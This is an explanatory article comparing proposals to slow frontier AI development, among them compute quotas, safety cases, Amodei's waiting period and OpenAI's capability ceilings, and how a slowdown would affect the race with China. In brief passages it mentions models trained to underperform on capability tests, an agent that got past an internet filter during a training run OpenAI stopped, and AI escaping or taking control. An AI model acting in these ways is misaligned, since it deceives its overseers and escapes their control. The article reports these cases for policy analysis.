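AI Futures Project sees this as a temporary measure. Its next option would reserve 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish, leaving only 5 percent for improving its models. The table applies these shares to the million-chip developer from the earlier example and to a newcomer with just enough chips for one frontier run.

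| | Developer with 1 million chips | Newcomer with 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 700,000 | 140,000 |
| Published safety research | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Training and experiments | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for a run that takes 200,000 chips 90 days | 360 days | 4.9 years |

The established developer could barely complete one run a year, and only if it did no experiments. The newcomer would have no realistic chance of doing so, and would have to find uses for 140,000 chips before it had a product to sell. The rule would cover "frontier AI companies", so a newcomer might be exempt until it had trained its first frontier model. An exemption would help competition, but it would also let a new company use all its chips for a single unrestricted run.

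A percentage quota also loosens as a company grows. If the established developer's stock of chips tripled in a year, its 5 percent quota would grow from 50,000 chips to 150,000, enough to finish the same run in 120 days instead of 360. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and use the results to adjust the quotas. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but auditors could look for signs of this in its research records.

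Auditors working inside the companies would also check how each company used its chips. A company could get around the customer quota by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and then buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would make companies agree to do neither.

The safety quota would be harder to check, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project avoids having to judge which research counts as safety by requiring companies to publish their results and nearly all their code. A company that used the quota's compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work but have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant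 to their real models. AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5 percent and raising the quota only if the system works.

Instead of these quotas, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research. Companies could train as much as they liked, but for AI research they could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. New models would then probably reach the public before companies used them to build the next ones. The rule would matter most if AI was greatly speeding up AI research, so people who doubt it will have less reason to object. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and most AI companies use their models for programming all day.

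Members of the group disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but they all support imposing them by the time AI can fully replace a company's human programmers, and they want to test milder versions before then. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

### Safety cases as a condition of continuing

Quotas and waiting periods slow careful and careless companies alike. AI Futures Project's last option is to limit risk directly, using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

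Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from people, during a set period. The government would average their estimates and enforce a maximum. The example given is 1 percent per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n months would be

0.99^(3n)

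This falls to 60 percent after about 17 months. A total risk of 40 percent seems extremely high, but AI Futures Project assumes in its example that the risk would be 75 percent at full speed and that the United States has to stay ahead of China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Nobody has shown that assessors can estimate such risks accurately. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Quotas would be harder to abuse in this way because auditors can count chips. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers limits on research compute for now, although the earlier proposal treated a well-run system of safety cases as the ideal.

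Permission to continue a reinforcement learning run could also depend on a safety case. Before each stage, the developer might have to show that the practice tasks can't affect real computer systems, that monitoring would detect an escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. For the run that OpenAI stopped in September 2026, any safety case that relied on the internet filter would have failed once an agent got past the filter, and OpenAI could have continued the run only after producing a better safety case.

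With an ordinary stop order, training continues until officials find a reason to halt it. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about the run than officials do. But chips may sit idle during each review, as with permits that need renewal.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down. His essay of 30 November 2026 outlines five principles for American legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and evaluators inside each company would have nearly the same access as employees. Officials could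 block training if a model posed an unacceptable risk or if its safety and security did not match its capabilities.

As described, this is weaker than a licensing system. A developer needs an assessment before it trains, but not a permit, so a newcomer wouldn't have to leave its chips idle while it waited for approval. The principles add no limits on existing chips.

The most unusual principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models each building the next without people being involved or understanding the process. He intends the waiting period to separate this from the simpler work companies already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data.

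Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

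The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During that time, the company will still use new models for safety and security research if it considers them safe enough. Lifland expects that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small in his model because research continued. If he is roughly right, delaying the start of one training run has much less effect than limiting the research that leads to the next.

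Much would depend on how well officials could judge a model's risk. Lifland supports the power to block training but expects disputed decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. Amodei would require a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little. He argues that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses. Evaluators inside the company would make it harder to comply in this way, provided they had the promised access and somebody acted on their findings.

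### OpenAI's proposed ceilings

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, laboratories would agree on a ceiling that would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

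OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave that piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods.

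OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is difficult partly because models divide text into pieces differently and laboratories may test them on different texts. A developer can't measure a model's perplexity before training it, so it would have to predict the score from smaller runs, or measure it during training and stop if the model reached the threshold.

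The larger problem is enforcement. Diario TI notes that the plan doesn't set the first ceiling, say who would check compliance, or specify the consequences for a company that ignored it. OpenAI argues that a laboratory slowing down alone can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same. That is true, but an agreement without inspectors wouldn't solve the problem. Such an agreement would also let the current leaders write the standards for later entrants. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law, though he welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

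### Whether China would overtake

The usual objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China wouldn't slow down too. AI Futures Project estimates that if American development halted, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up, twice as long as Scher and colleagues expect. It puts the current American lead at four to eight months but expects Chinese progress to slow without new American models and methods to copy.

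ChinaTalk examines two ways in which the United States might slow down. In the first, the government limits companies' compute or their use of AI in research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. On the estimates described earlier, a doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, so American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about 3.25 months of a 13-month lead.

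AI Futures Project's quotas are much stricter. If a laboratory now uses half its compute for research and training, a limit of 5 percent is a tenfold cut. Assuming Chinese laboratories changed nothing, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. The same formula would give a lead of about two months, or five and a half months if, as AI Futures Project assumes, published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The formula may not hold for such a sudden change, but it suggests that ChinaTalk's optimism is better justified for moderate limits than for strict ones.

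In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. If they waited an extra six months, the best public Chinese models would at first be about one month behind the best public American ones instead of seven. But Chinese laboratories would also wait six more months to learn from each new American model. If copying puts them about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, the real gap would stay roughly the same, and ChinaTalk thinks it might even widen.

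This second approach protects the lead because it doesn't slow development. American companies could use their more powerful, unreleased models to build the next ones, which a waiting period tries to prevent. ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine release delays with limits on compute. American companies would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

Both scenarios depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following. American companies have made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering that reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But when a model works as a programmer on a customer's computer, the customer still sees every file it edits and every test it runs. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories have copied most in coding. Coding is also the skill that matters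 most for automating AI research.

American companies can't yet protect their models from the best government hackers, so moving faster might just give China better models to steal. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later, when models are more dangerous.

How long the slowdown has to last matters more than the exact size of the lead. Amodei's 60 to 90 days fit within most of these estimates. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would therefore pause AI research soon and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

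An international pause would need stronger checks than a domestic one. AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because neither side could verify what the other's chips were doing. It therefore wants engineers to develop ways of modifying existing chips so that they can only run finished models. These modifications would face the same technical problems as new inference-only chips.
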